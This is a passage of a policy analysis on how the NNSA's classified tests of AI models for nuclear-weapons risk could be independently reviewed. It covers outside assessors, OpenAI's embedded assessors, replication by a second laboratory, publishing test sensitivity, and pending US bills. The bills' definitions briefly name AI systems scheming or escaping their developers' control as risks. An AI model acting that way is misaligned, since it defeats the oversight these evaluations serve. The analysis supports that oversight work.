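In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Mingyan (Iris) Liu for reviewers of this kind, covering the classified cyber benchmarks that Trump ordered in June. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors of the standards. These centres work mainly for a government sponsor and already have secure premises and suitable staff. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

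Part of this is easy to apply to nuclear tests. The NNSA could let outside reviewers examine its test set on its classified computers and still keep the final say.

Finding the reviewers would be harder. The centres Liu names have experience in AI and cybersecurity, but only people who know the important steps in making a nuclear weapon can judge whether a test covers them. Most of those people work at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. These laboratories are also federally funded research centres, but their main sponsor is the NNSA. Anthropic thanks the DOE laboratories for their part in the project, so they could be reviewing their own work. A nuclear reviewer needs to be independent of the NNSA. Liu's argument about money matters less here, because the NNSA doesn't depend on AI developers for its funding.

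A mixed panel might come close. Retired weapons designers could look for subjects the tests leave out, although they would share some of their former colleagues' blind spots. Two other checks take no skill in weapon design. AI specialists with Q clearances could check the elicitation, and a statistician could check that the graders didn't know which model was the positive control.

The terms of access matter as much as the choice of reviewers. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" at the company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had promised in September that such evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed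 to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research is one of the four, and if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts its assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

A nuclear reviewer who saw only a summary the NNSA chose would have the same problem. To judge the tests, the reviewer would need to see the prompts, the model's full answers and the experts' reasons for their marks. The reviewer would also need to talk to the experts alone, because an expert who thinks the test set neglects a subject is more likely to say so in private.

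Assessors inside the developer could check the company's part of the process, mostly without a nuclear clearance. They could confirm which version of the model the company sent to the NNSA, whether it had removed the model's refusals, and whether it released the model before any results came back. Developers may soon have more such assessors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's new SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. But an auditor paid by the developer has the conflict of interest that Liu's proposal avoids, and would need a clearance and a need-to-know to see the NNSA's questions.

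### A second laboratory

The NNSA could also ask a second laboratory to repeat the test with its own questions. If each laboratory's test has a 70% chance of detecting a dangerous model, and the two tests' errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

Now suppose that 20% of dangerous models are dangerous in a way that neither laboratory thinks to test for. To catch 70% of all dangerous models, each laboratory must then catch 87.5% of the rest. The chance that both miss a dangerous model is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125², or about 21%. The second test still helps, because one laboratory alone would miss 30%, but adding more laboratories that overlook the same dangers could not bring the figure below 20%.

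A team with a different background would therefore be more useful than a third American laboratory. Britain is an obvious candidate because it designs its own warheads and exchanges some nuclear secrets with the United States under a 1958 agreement. The NNSA could then say publicly whether the two teams had agreed, without revealing their questions.

### Congress and its auditors

Members of Congress can receive classified reports, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for them, has staff with clearances. Few of these people could tell a good question about weapon design from a poor one, but they could ask three questions with short answers that a legislator can understand: whether the NNSA had ever tried its test on a model known to be dangerous, how many of the planted secrets the experts had found, and who had chosen those secrets.

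Biden's yearly assessment, now lapsed, was for the President and not for Congress.

### Publishing the method without the questions

The NNSA could publish a lot about a test without describing its contents. A useful statement would give the model's version and the date, and say whether the model's refusals were active and whether it could search a technical library. It would also say how many hours the experts spent, what counted as a worrying result, and how sensitive the experts' testing was on a positive control.

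With that last figure, outsiders would no longer have to invent numbers for the calculation. If the NNSA's experts had found 28 of 40 planted facts, and the test caught dangerous models at the same rate, a negative result would lower an estimated 10% chance that a model is dangerous to about 3.2%. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 23%, and might reasonably ask for a better test.

An adversary would learn from the same statement that the test misses 30% of what it is meant to detect, but not which 30%. A breakdown by subject would be riskier, since it could show which steps the government finds hardest to test or considers most important. The NNSA could limit the breakdown to nuclear explosives, nuclear material and radiological devices, or publish only the overall figure.

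The public would still have to believe the number. The NNSA could raise its score by planting facts that are easy to find, so cleared reviewers should choose the facts and confirm the count.

### Bills that would give the Energy Department a permanent role

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have proposed making the nuclear tests a legal duty again. Their *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (ATOMIC Act, H.R. 9965, U.S. Congress, 2026) would direct the NNSA to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program. Maloy told KSL that people in government "are evaluating risks to highly classified information, like nuclear information" (*Can we keep AI from risking national security?*, 2026). She said this about two months after Trump rescinded NSM-25, so her remark is weak evidence that some testing had continued without it.

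The proposed ATOMIC Act would apply to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years and require them to give the government secure access to their models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026)). KSL reports that it could also cover developers that use very large amounts of computing power in training.

The bill defines an "AI nuclear incident" more clearly than Biden's memorandum defined the risk. The definition includes technical help likely to serve someone who is unlawfully developing a nuclear weapon and, separately, generating Restricted Data. A model that explained reprocessing to a covert programme could therefore cause an incident without revealing a secret. The definition also covers losing control of weapons or facilities, interference by terrorists or foreign adversaries, and scheming by an AI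 system.

DOE would report to Congress within a year and then annually for the programme's seven years. Jacobs' office says these reports would cover trends, capabilities and risks, and include a recommendation on whether more legislation is needed. The office doesn't mention a statement on whether the methods are adequate, which NSM-25 required and which would be more useful for interpreting a negative result.

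The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would give DOE a broader testing role. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a partly classified testing programme at the department, mandatory for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could not release such a model without taking part, and would face daily fines for breaking the rules. The programme would cover many dangers, including loss of control and weaponisation by foreign adversaries, so nuclear weapons might be only a small part of the testing.

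One provision that bears directly on Khlaaf's argument would require developers to hand over their training data on request, along with the model's weights and code. Cleared officials could then search the data for leaked secrets instead of assuming it contained none. If a model produced something classified, they could also investigate whether the information was in its training data or the model had inferred it.

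*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would have DOE's laboratories help NIST and other agencies define hazard levels for AI, modelled on DOE's categories for nuclear facilities. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government would publish them, and the safeguards required at each, within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to their models and facilities. Publishing the levels might force the government to say what kind of nuclear help it considers dangerous, and for whom, which would partly provide the clearer threat model that Stephenson wants. The examiners would check the companies' safeguards, but the proposal doesn't provide for anyone to check the NNSA's questions.

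Three of the newest bills, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. The SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors include Jacobs and Maloy, is still a discussion draft. A Commerce regulator would need the NNSA's help to judge nuclear risk, as Commerce did under Biden's memorandum.

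Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only over a severe risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge. An NNSA finding that a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon would apparently not be grounds for stopping the model's release. The draft is early and private, so Anthropic may still change it.

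None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. H.R. 9965 went to the House science committee in July (ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026)), and in August AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) still listed its introduction as the only action. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

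Democrats will then control both houses, and some Republicans are interested too. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until the change, hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). But Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026), and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every member votes, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.
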